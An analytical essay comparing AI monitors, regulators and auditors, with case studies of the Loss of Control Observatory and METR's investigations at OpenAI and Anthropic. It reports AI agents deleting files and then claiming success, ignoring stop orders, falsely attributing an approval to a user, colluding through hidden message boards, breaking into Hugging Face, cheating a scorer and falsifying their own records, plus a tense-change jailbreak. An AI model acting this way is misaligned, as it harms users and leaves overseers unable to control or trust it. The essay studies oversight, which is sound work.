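# Independent monitors of frontier AI compared with regulators and commercial auditors

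## What monitors, regulators, enforcement bodies and auditors do

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them, including chatbots, coding tools, and agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as sending email or editing files). A few companies develop these models, and several kinds of outside body now watch them. Some observe and publish their findings, some charge a fee to check a company's claims, and others can demand documents, order changes or seek fines. People often call all of this "oversight", but the bodies differ greatly in what they can find out and in what happens afterwards.

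### Why the watching continues after release

Companies test a model before they release it, sometimes with outside help. These tests don't settle how the model will behave with customers, so monitoring it after release still matters. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evaluation gap" between test results and real-world behaviour and give three reasons for it.

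Many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) fail to measure the ability they are meant to measure, because a model can often reach the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. A good score is also weak evidence of how a model will behave in use. In one study that the survey cites, researchers tuned language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models. Testers also cannot list in advance everything that people will try. In another experiment, putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get round a model's safety training. Models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, which makes a clean test result harder to interpret.

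Agents widen the gap between the model a company tests and the system its customers use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that what a frontier system can do depends on its context, its prompt, the tools connected to it and the other software it interacts with. For example, a customer may connect a model to a drive full of invoices after the company has tested it.

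Companies hold most of the evidence about that customer. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) sorts it into three kinds: which products contain which model, how people use those products, and what harm follows. Firms that host models hold much of the first kind, and firms that build applications hold much of the second. Outsiders rely on surveys, web traffic estimates and public complaints. Even the companies' evidence is incomplete. If somebody downloads an open model and runs it on private hardware, there may be no central record of its use.

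*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) concludes that governments should lead the collection of this information, and draws on examples from other industries. The US Food and Drug Administration tracks the effects of medicines across the population, and it can then change a warning label or take a drug off the market. Transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries, and incident reporting in healthcare works best where standard corrective actions follow. These examples support monitoring that leads to action more than they support observation alone. Critics could object that chat logs are private, that usage figures are valuable to competitors, and that a detailed incident report could help someone repeat the harm. These seem like better reasons to limit who sees the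 logs than to stop everyone outside the company from seeing them.

According to Bengio and colleagues, by February 2026 China, the European Union and the United States had all started on measures to produce more evidence about risks, such as disclosure rules and incident reporting. But monitoring released products misses models that are still in training or testing, which have no customers to report problems. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they sell.

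### Four kinds of body, and one deleted folder

Each body has a remit, which defines what it is assigned to examine and what it may do with the result. The bodies differ in who gives them their mandate, who their client is, what they can compel, and what they issue.

A monitor, which some writers call an observatory, observes AI systems and publishes what it finds, and it has no power to give orders or grant approval. A regulator is a public body that supervises companies under a law and can demand information or changes. An enforcement body establishes breaches of law and seeks or imposes penalties. It may be part of a regulator or separate from it, as a state attorney general is in the United States. An auditor is an outside party that checks a company's claims or practices against a stated standard, under an engagement, and gives a conclusion. (Bengio and colleagues use "audit" more loosely,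 to include reviews that a company carries out on itself. The narrower sense is more useful for a comparison of outsiders.)

| Body | Mandate from | Client | Can compel | Issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Its founders, a funder or a group of governments | The public, or whoever asked for the findings | Nothing | Published findings |
| Regulator | A statute | The public | Information and changes in conduct | Requests, guidance, orders |
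| Enforcement body | A statute or constitution | The public | Evidence, through legal process | Complaints, settlements, penalties |
| Auditor | A contract, which a law may require | Usually the company that engages it | Only what the contract or the law allows | A conclusion against a standard |

In an invented case, a small accounting firm subscribes to an AI agent already on general sale, connects it to the firm's shared drive and tells it to delete duplicate invoices. The agent deletes three years of client files and then sends a message that the job is complete. The owner posts screenshots online.

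A monitor's staff start by checking whether the screenshots look genuine. They ask the owner for the agent's log, compare the case with similar ones and publish an entry recording one credible report of an agent destroying files outside its instructions, cause unknown. They can also ask the AI company for its records, but the company can ignore them. They can't tell how often such failures happen, because firms that run the same clean-up without trouble don't post about it.

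A regulator can require a company to explain what happened if the law covers the event, but an AI agent deleting one firm's files might well fall below the threshold for a reportable incident. If the law does cover it, the regulator could obtain the logs, learn that two hundred other customers made the same complaint, and order the company to make the agent ask before it deletes anything.

An enforcement body investigates whether the company broke the law. If, for example, the company's website promised that its agent never deletes a file without permission, lawyers have to prove that the promise was false and that the law forbids false promises of that kind. The case ends in a settlement, a penalty or a dismissal, and the public would learn very little from a dismissal about whether the agent is safe.

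The AI company has a written rule that its staff review every report of destructive behaviour within three days, and it hires an auditor to check whether they do. The auditor samples fifty reports, finds that staff reviewed forty-eight of them in time, and concludes that the company largely follows its rule. That conclusion is correct, but the auditor may never hear of the accounting firm, and the audit does not recover the firm's lost files. The auditor reports first to the company, which paid for the audit, and the contract may determine who else can read the findings.

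### The case for observatories

*Algorithms under scrunity* (2026), a post on the blog of the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, argues for monitoring bodies. It is one author's argument, published without a personal byline, and does not necessarily represent the institute's view, according to a note at its end.

The author envisions observatories as independent bodies in which researchers, civil society groups, policymakers and affected people document how AI works in practice. Regulators have enforcement powers, but the author says they often lack resources, face political constraints and react after the fact. In the author's view, observatories lack legal authority but are more agile and independent, and are free to look for patterns early. This lets them act as the "eyes" of democratic governance and find problems for regulators to deal with. The author argues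 that companies commission corporate audits mainly to limit their liability, whereas an observatory answers to the public interest and nobody can suppress its findings or disclose only the convenient ones.

The same post lists five weaknesses of observatories. First, money from governments or companies may soften an observatory's criticism, as may the movement of staff between industry and oversight, and companies may come to dominate a body that includes them. Second, many observatories lack the skilled people, data and steady funds that monitoring needs. Third, they have no democratic mandate. Fourth, institutions can ignore what observatories publish. Fifth, most of the well-resourced observatories are in the Global North.

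The first of those weaknesses undercuts the contrast with auditors. Whether anyone can suppress a body's findings depends on who funds it and what its staff signed to see the evidence, and calling it an observatory settles neither point. The author's examples include AI Watch, which belongs to the European Commission, so the definition can hardly require independence from government. The illustrations of harm concern welfare, hiring and credit rather than frontier AI. The most striking is SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud that hit poor and migrant neighbourhoods hardest. The author suggests that an observatory could have spotted the pattern earlier, which may be true, but a court stopped the system.

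The HIIG post is probably consistent with much of this, since it presents observatories as a complement to regulation and calls for policymakers to make AI developers hand over data. An observatory with a right to that data would be relying on a regulator's power to compel disclosure.

### Independence is one thing and neutrality another

A body can be independent or neutral without being both. It is independent if neither the company it examines nor a government controls its money, people, access or publications. It is neutral if it applies the same rules of evidence to companies, governments and policy positions.

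An observatory on the HIIG model would be independent if it had an endowment that no company or ministry could touch and staff who could publish whatever they liked. But in that model, one function of observatories is to contest "technosolutionist" frameworks, which treat new technology as the best or only answer to social problems. That is a legitimate job for somebody, but if the observatory studied an AI tutor that worked well, readers would want to know whether its staff held the good results to the same standard as bad ones.

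The *International AI Safety Report* is nearly the reverse. World leaders mandated it at a summit in 2023, and countries and international organisations nominate its advisory panel. Part of its secretariat sits in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the British Crown owns the copyright. These ties leave it some way short of independence from governments. AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, also reviewed the draft. Yet the report follows the rules of a neutral body. Bengio and colleagues weigh published research, and their findings are non-prescriptive, meaning that they describe what is the case and how certain it is without recommending specific policies. They also report that they had full discretion over the content, which would mean that the report depends on governments for sponsorship and staff but that no government could veto the text.

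The two faults need different solutions, because a new funder will not correct a biased study, and strict rules of evidence will not stop a minister from closing a unit.

### Capture and its routes

Capture is a persistent bias in a body's work towards the interests of those it examines, or of those who fund or appoint it. The idea comes from the study of regulators. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits that industry. The state has the power to coerce, which no company has, and Stigler listed four ways an industry might use this power: cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, curbs on substitute products (butter producers, for example, would like to suppress margarine) and official price-fixing. Industries tend to win these favours because a small group of producers, each with a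 lot at stake, can organise to lobby and finance campaigns, while consumers are many and each loses only a little.

Stigler's best illustration is the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when road haulage was starting to take business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a lorry that served a single railway station, but only 7,000 on one that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler then tried to predict the limits across the states from three things: how many lorries farmers owned, how long the average rail haul was (lorries threatened short hauls most) and how good the roads were. Together they accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel lorries and about a quarter for six-wheel ones. That is decent evidence that organised interests shaped a rule, but it falls well short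 of supporting Stigler's "as a rule" claim, which an essay in ProMarket fifty years later called an overclaim and listed first among the article's weaknesses. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, add that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in the article.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. Their definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, requires that regulation consistently or repeatedly turn from the public interest towards the industry's, and that this happen "by the intent and action of the industry itself". The definition has to be wider for bodies that watch AI, because governments as well as companies can improperly influence a monitor. Monitors also have no coercive powers for a company to exploit, so a company could instead want a reassuring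 statement, a delay or silence.

Money is the most obvious threat to independence. An auditor hopes the client will return next year, and a monitor hopes its grant will continue. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality unless the incentives are right. Relying on access that a company can withdraw creates much the same pressure. This matters more for AI monitors than for the railway commissions of the classic literature, which were backed by statute. A monitor that needs a company's permission to see logs or an unreleased model may lose access after a harsh report. Voluntary access depends on goodwill, as Stein and colleagues point out, so it may also skew which companies outsiders learn most about.

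The third route is jobs. In Stigler's theory, as ProMarket (2021) summarises it, an industry rewards helpful politicians with work after they leave politics. Carpenter and Moss mention an American telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a series of decisions that suited the industry. Little more than a year later, the commissioner left to become a vice-president at a company the agency regulated.

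AI developers know what went into the training data, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. A body that hears about these things only from the developer will tend to see the problem in the developer's terms, even if the developer offers it no reward. This can easily lead to a shared outlook, in which the watchers have the same training, friends and assumptions as the people they watch. Carpenter and Moss's collection has a chapter on each subject, one by Nolan McCarty on complexity and capacity and one by James Kwak on "cultural capture". The classic text on shared outlook dates from 1892, when Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the older the commission grew, the more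 it would "take the business and railroad view of things".

The last route is political. A government that appoints a body's head or sets its yearly budget can steer its work without asking for changes to a report. It may want the body to be more lenient with a national champion or stricter with a company that is out of favour.

All six routes are easy to find, but finding one proves little. Carpenter and Moss argue that Olney's letter, which writers have quoted for decades as evidence that the railways captured the commission, shows only what one interested observer predicted. They also argue that the commissioner's new job makes capture plausible but does not prove it. Moss and Carpenter call capture weak when the public still gains from the regulation, though less than it could, and strong when the regulation does net harm. They suspect that the strong form is far less common. By their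 standard of evidence, a company's fee or a former employee on an AI monitor's staff shows only that a route exists. Showing capture would take evidence that the monitor's findings changed, such as a paragraph that disappeared between drafts for no technical reason, or a pattern of gentler verdicts on one company than on a rival with the same record.

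## The Loss of Control Observatory: monitoring from public reports

The Loss of Control Observatory tracks cases in which AI systems already in public use act against their users' wishes. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank in London, runs it and finds the cases in screenshots and chat logs that people post on X. The Observatory works much like the monitor in the invented case of the deleted client files, except that a language model does most of the reading. It doesn't need AI companies' consent or access to their records.

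Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe the method and the first results in *Scheming in the wild*. They were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, where an AI system works towards something its user or developer doesn't want and conceals it. Most earlier evidence of scheming came from experiments, and critics objected that some of these practically invited the model to misbehave. Databases of AI incidents didn't fill the gap, because they draw mostly on news stories, and an agent that deletes somebody's folder rarely makes the news. They can also be slow. Even the EU's AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, whereas Shaffer Shane and colleagues think an emergency response might need the information within hours.

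### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The first step is to search X for posts that mention AI or a particular AI product and contain either a word that suggests misbehaviour ("bypass", "gaslight", "without permission") or a strong reaction ("yikes", a skull emoji). Each post must also include an image or a link to a shared chat. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, this search returned 3,391,950 posts.

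A cheap language model then removed the posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep anything borderline, which left 183,420 posts. The paper's abstract calls these "transcripts", which slightly overstates what they are, since a post could get this far with any image attached.

Next, Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model made by Anthropic, read each remaining post with its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. The researchers told it to choose the lower score when in doubt, treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, and mark down jokes, adverts and cases where the user had deliberately provoked the behaviour. A post needed at least 5 to count. At that level, the post clearly shows behaviour that looks misaligned or covert, and an innocent explanation is less likely than a scheming-related one, though the evidence may be partial, the behaviour minor or the source a bit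 doubtful. The researchers excluded posts about experiments, which left 895 reports, then merged duplicates to get 698 incidents.

Of those, 516 scored exactly 5, and only 30 scored 7 or more. The only one to score 8 involved an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post attacking him by name. This case is unusually well documented because the maintainer wrote his own account and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which contained no request for anything of the kind.

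Most of the Observatory's cases are relatively small. In one, an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, cleared hundreds of emails out of an inbox while its user kept telling it to stop. In another, Claude generated a message approving the release of a website, released it, and then attributed the approval to the user. The Observatory counts behaviour as "scheming-related" if it shows either misalignment or concealment, so neither case had to show both. It also concedes that incompetence may explain the worst damage better than any hidden aim. For example, the coding agent Claude Code ran a command that wiped out a live system holding two and a half years of students' work.

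"Loss of control" is therefore a strong name for what the observatory counts. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI reserves the term for situations in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. In one of the observatory's August cases, described in Arab 48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), an OpenClaw agent in Australia removed a stranger from the waiting list for a morning gym class to make room for its user. The agent behaved badly, but the user could presumably still have switched it off.

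### How far to trust the scores

The human check on the scoring was small, with two expert reviewers scoring 52 posts. The paper compares nine language models with the reviewers' consensus, usually the average of their two scores. It measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 minus the ratio of the summed squared gaps between two sets of scores to the sum expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The two reviewers reached 0.70 with each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 with their consensus, which the paper describes as exceeding human agreement. This comparison somewhat favors the model, because an average varies less than one person's score and because the model was chosen as the best of nine on the same 52 posts.

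I'd worry more about how rare the real cases are, but that is a point about arithmetic and needs no expertise in AI.

Only about 1 in 200 of the screened posts scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to 0.2 per cent of the posts that deserved a lower score, about 365 of the 895 reports, or two-fifths, would be false. A test on 52 posts can't detect an error rate that low. The highest-scoring incidents were read individually, but three-quarters of the 895 are at the bottom of the qualifying range. It would be better to have people check a few hundred of the 895, chosen at random.

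The scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, also scores posts about its own maker's products, since many of the posts concern Claude. The paper reports no test of whether it scores these posts more leniently than posts about a competitor's model. The researchers had already run nine models on the same posts, so checking this would take little extra work.

Duplicates are a further source of error, since one story can produce dozens of posts. The OpenClaw email case alone accounted for 112. The authors first grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. Finally they reviewed every group of three or more posts. (They call this review manual, but an appendix lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the software for it, so it isn't clear how much of it people did.)

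The result looks mostly sensible, with some slips. The paper counts five posts about Replit, a coding tool, as five incidents. According to its own descriptions, one was a round-up of failures by several companies' agents, and two were later reports of events already on the list. One of those events, the deletion of a company's database, appears to be a case that Fortune covered in July 2025, before the study period began. A handful of such errors hardly matters in a total of 698, and the paper acknowledges that its count could be slightly too high or too low.

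### Why a rising count may not mean a rising rate

The study's most quoted result is a 4.9-fold rise in incidents, from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32, which is far too large to be chance. But the count is the product of three things: how many tasks people give to AI systems, the share of those tasks in which an incident happens, and the share of incidents that someone posts on X and the classifier accepts. Only the second describes how the systems behave. Dividing the rise in the count by the rise in use and then by the rise in posting would isolate the change in behavior. The true figures for use and posting are not public, so this table uses invented ones.

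| Assumed rise in use | Assumed rise in the share of incidents posted | Implied change in incidents per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.9 times as many |
| 2-fold | None | 2.5 times as many |
| 3-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.1 times as many |
| 4-fold | 1.7-fold | 0.7 times as many |

Under the first assumption, the systems got much worse. Under the third, they barely changed, and under the last, they improved by more than a quarter even though the count rose almost fivefold.

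The paper addresses part of this problem, with decent evidence that people weren't simply complaining more about AI. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, both much less than incidents did. In a regression, incidents grew by about 47 per cent a month. After controlling for both kinds of posts, the growth was lower but still clear, at roughly 27 per cent a month by the same conversion.

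The volume of discussion about AI is a much weaker measure of use. The number of people who give an agent access to their files could have grown far faster than the number who talk about AI, and OpenClaw only came out in November 2025. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use, more capable models and changed reporting habits as possible causes of the rise in reported incidents, alongside a greater tendency to scheme. They also acknowledge that they don't know how many times a model could have schemed and didn't. AI companies hold much of that information. Shaffer Shane has called on them to disclose the incidents they detect, including minor ones and near misses, according to Arab 48, but calculating a rate would also require usage figures.

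The later counts should be read with the same care. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the centre's 28 August release, gives 306 incidents for July 2026 against 158 for June. The near-doubling was widely reported. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) is typical of the coverage, and a training page from the Royal Australian Air Force repeats the comparison.

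However, July's average of 9.9 incidents a day was about the same as the 10.0 in the last month of the first study. June was quiet, and the July rise mostly returned the count to its early-spring level. The observatory logged a record 338 incidents in the 30 days to 7 August, or 11.3 a day, slightly above a March peak of 10.5. In July, OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and such news may well prompt people to post. If use grew by 10 per cent between June and July and people became 50 per cent more likely to post, the near-doubling in reported incidents would represent a rise of about 17 per cent in incidents per task.

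### What people don't post

Software developers posted most of the 2026 cases, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). The record therefore includes many cases of coding agents deleting databases, but few from hospitals, schools and government offices. The published search terms are in English. Many engineers can't share logs from work because the logs are confidential. Users who are successfully deceived by a system also have nothing to post, which is a limitation for a project about covert behaviour.

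The Loss of Control Observatory says the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than its count. That seems right, given how many people use these systems, but it doesn't make the count any better for comparing companies. If Claude appears more often than another model, that may be because more of the developers on X use Claude. The Observatory acknowledges that its method cannot establish which models are more prone to scheme.

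People can also fake a screenshot, or stage a conversation and leave out the part where they asked for the bad behaviour. A link to a shared chat is harder to forge, but it doesn't capture agents that work outside a chat window. The observatory relies mainly on its scoring model to reject implausible posts, and its researchers looked into the background of some cases themselves. They compare their data with the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Not every Yellow Card can be verified, but a cluster of them is still a useful warning. The comparison is fair but limited, because the Yellow Card scheme belongs to the medicines regulator, which has legal powers to investigate a cluster, while the observatory can only ask for information.

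### Free of the companies, funded by the state

An AI company would find it hard to cut off the observatory's evidence after a harsh report. X is a partial exception, because it supplies the posts through its data service and belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of Grok, one of the models in the study. The scoring prompt and main search terms are public, so a sceptic could repeat much of the work. Outsiders can rarely do that with evidence that a company shares in confidence.

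A fund at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models itself, paid for the prototype and the drafting of the paper. Nothing in the paper suggests that the institute shaped the results, but the acknowledgement doesn't give the terms of the grant, so readers can't tell whether officials could comment on a draft or delay it. The funding has already confused some of the press. PhoneArena (2026) reported that "UK regulators are calling for emergency measures", but the call came from a think tank with no regulatory power.

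Neutrality is harder to judge than independence here, because the Centre for Long-Term Resilience has its own policy aims. A copy of its AI page on Longterm Wiki lists support for frontier AI regulation among its areas of work. In an older description of itself, the centre names research on existential risk and some ideas from effective altruism (a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources) among its inspirations. The July count makes no recommendations, but it reached the public alongside policy demands. Arab 48 reports that the observatory wants the British government to make companies detect and report serious incidents, and to give the authorities emergency powers that could include temporary limits on some AI services.

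A rising count helps that case, but this doesn't show that the count is biased. An organisation trying to cause alarm probably wouldn't have told its scoring model to choose the lower number. But re-reading a random sample of the 895 reports would carry more weight if people with no position on regulation did it.

### The OECD's monitor

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor works from news reports. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes it as mostly automated, with about 330 new incident reports a month in 2025. That total is close to the observatory's only by coincidence, because the OECD monitor covers AI harms of every kind. The AI Incident Database, a research project that also draws heavily on the news, added 148 incidents between May and July 2026 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026). The observatory logged more than twice as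 many in July alone. Monitors that depend on journalists miss most of the small failures that developers post about, but they benefit from any checking the journalists did.

The OECD attaches a notice to its entries that they do not represent the official views of the organisation or its member countries. This presumably spares it from seeking governments' agreement on each one, but it also means that no government endorses them. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is the monitor's entry on the observatory's July count, and its summary is labelled as AI-generated. The monitor recorded more than 300 incidents as a single entry because it was classifying a news story about them. The entry lists "cyberattacks on real individuals" among its reasons for including the story. Arab 48 explains that those attacks happened during a cybersecurity test,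 so they would not belong in the observatory's count of systems in ordinary use.

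## METR at OpenAI and Anthropic: investigating with the company's consent

The Loss of Control Observatory doesn't need a company's permission, but it can't see models that a company is still testing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies such models from inside the companies, with their consent. It can't give orders, so it is a monitor rather than a regulator, although some of its work is close to auditing. It also reviews companies' own risk reports and judges whether the evidence supports the conclusions. In the second half of 2026 it published two large investigations, one into a break-in by OpenAI's agents and the other into how fast Anthropic is improving its models.

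### Donations and free credits

METR started as a project of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and announced in December 2023 that it was becoming a separate organisation. It relies on donations and, according to its *Updates*, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, for work that includes investigating incidents and tracking how much AI speeds up AI development. Its earlier grants were smaller. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR from a group of philanthropic funders, as its part of a $38 million programme with the research organisation RAND.

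METR takes no payment from companies for assessing them, but it accepts free access to their models and free credits for running them. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have provided these, and says it uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Credits used to read a company's own logs don't help METR elsewhere, but credits used for its general research save it money, so it still receives some financial benefit from the companies.

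METR promises to reduce its conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in the relevant report. It also has ties to governments. It is a partner of the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. In *Why donate?*, its appeal to donors, METR describes independent funding as part of how it keeps its research accurate.

That argument is only about money. METR labels each of its published model evaluations as a partnership with the developer or as work without company involvement. Of the 15 on its list, 12 are partnerships. The other three cover models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR has worked without a company's help mainly when it didn't need any. Anthropic's interview notes and OpenAI's internal logs aren't public, so METR needs the companies to share them.

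### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but many found a way to leave messages for one another. Hundreds of them then broke into Hugging Face. The UN's scientific panel on AI later issued a brief on the incident, but METR's investigators had seen the evidence first-hand.

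METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers systems that OpenAI was testing. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI says it did not intend for production. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, but OpenAI had switched off the filters against hacking for the test.

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who are on METR's staff, and Ryan Greenblatt, who according to METR was a Redwood Research staff member working under a contract with METR. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) presents the investigation as the work of both organisations. It gives Greenblatt's title as chief scientist of Redwood, an AI safety group, as does Redwood's own copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and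 collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI first planned one two-day visit, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. It invited the team back on 5 and 6 August, after the investigators questioned in their first draft how OpenAI had put the data together, and again on 15 and 16 August, after they listed gaps in the data in their second draft. For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 agent transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it used a simpler search for every agent that had used the main message board, which raised the total to about 1,300. The team also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

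These return visits are good evidence that the arrangement can work. METR could not compel OpenAI to hand over anything, but it could list the missing evidence in a public report, and OpenAI chose to supply more. The extra time also let the investigators correct mistakes. Until the third visit, they thought a recurring label in the messages referred to a stage of some project, but it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the activity.

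METR published its ideas on how outsiders should investigate such incidents a day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder summarised the access that METR thought a thorough investigation would need, and the table compares this with the access the team had at OpenAI.

| Access for a thorough investigation | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only, because OpenAI had deactivated the research model |
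| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

### What METR found, and how it read the evidence

Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they aimed mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it, and less at stealing answers. Some identified the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found that they succeeded in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, only in small and obvious trials, but warned that it might have missed subtler cases.

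The material was too long for three people to read in six days, since many single transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. The investigators left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked what they could by hand. They found that one agent had left out much of the data behind an early chart and that another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They expect other errors remain.

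GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. METR found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it summarised a malicious and deceptive code change without making clear that it was malicious. METR didn't catch the model lying, but could not rule this out and was not confident it would have noticed. Using a competitor's model might have avoided the problem, but OpenAI would probably have had to send that competitor its most sensitive logs. The Observatory has a milder form of the same problem when Claude scores posts about Claude.

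METR tested OpenAI's claim that the data were complete by drawing 100 messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It estimated that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, and that it had a bit over 90 per cent of what those agents did there. The main findings look sound on that basis, because the missing tenth could hardly reduce the count of attackers from 700 to a handful. Claims about why the agents acted are weaker because they depend more on the AI's interpretation.

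### Scope and redaction at OpenAI

OpenAI influenced the report most through its scope. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of which closely matched ones METR had already proposed in public. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the benchmark's design had contributed to the misbehaviour. METR found that it had. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the benchmark's target programs are impossible to break into in the required way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. This finding is useful, but it is also less awkward for OpenAI than a fault in its training would be. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and its plans to prevent a repeat.

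OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI says its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. METR told readers about both facts but did not investigate either, so someone who read only the findings could think the problem lasted less than three weeks.

Before publication, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the models' written reasoning. The private version had more than a hundred, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some background on how the research model was trained and used. METR states at the top that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions. METR also changed the structure, emphasis and tone of some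 passages in response to OpenAI's comments.

### Eleven weeks of Anthropic's data

METR spent much longer at Anthropic than at OpenAI but published much less of the evidence. It worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and published its report on 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, quotes long passages of the report. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power it uses for training, staff surveys and records of past efficiency gains. METR also held about 15 interviews, which covered a wide range of topics but not the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share.

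METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR's researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The clearest support comes from an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark scores into one number. That number has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

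Much of this depends on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier reported a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5 (the technical document that accompanies the model's release). Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed. An outside monitor would probably have missed much of the acceleration.

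The figure could still be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may be slower on messier ones. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. METR's team had some disagreements about the evidence, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

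METR gave the least weight to the most dramatic numbers, which came from informal polls where staff estimated that the latest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. It called these estimates very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and partly because one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. An engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

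### Total acceleration and AI's share of it

A company can speed up because it hires more people, buys more computers, has a run of good ideas or gets more help from AI. Total acceleration compares its present pace with its past pace, whatever caused the change. The speed-up caused by AI compares its present pace with the pace it would manage today if its staff worked without AI. Nobody can observe that pace directly, so any figure for it depends on judgement.

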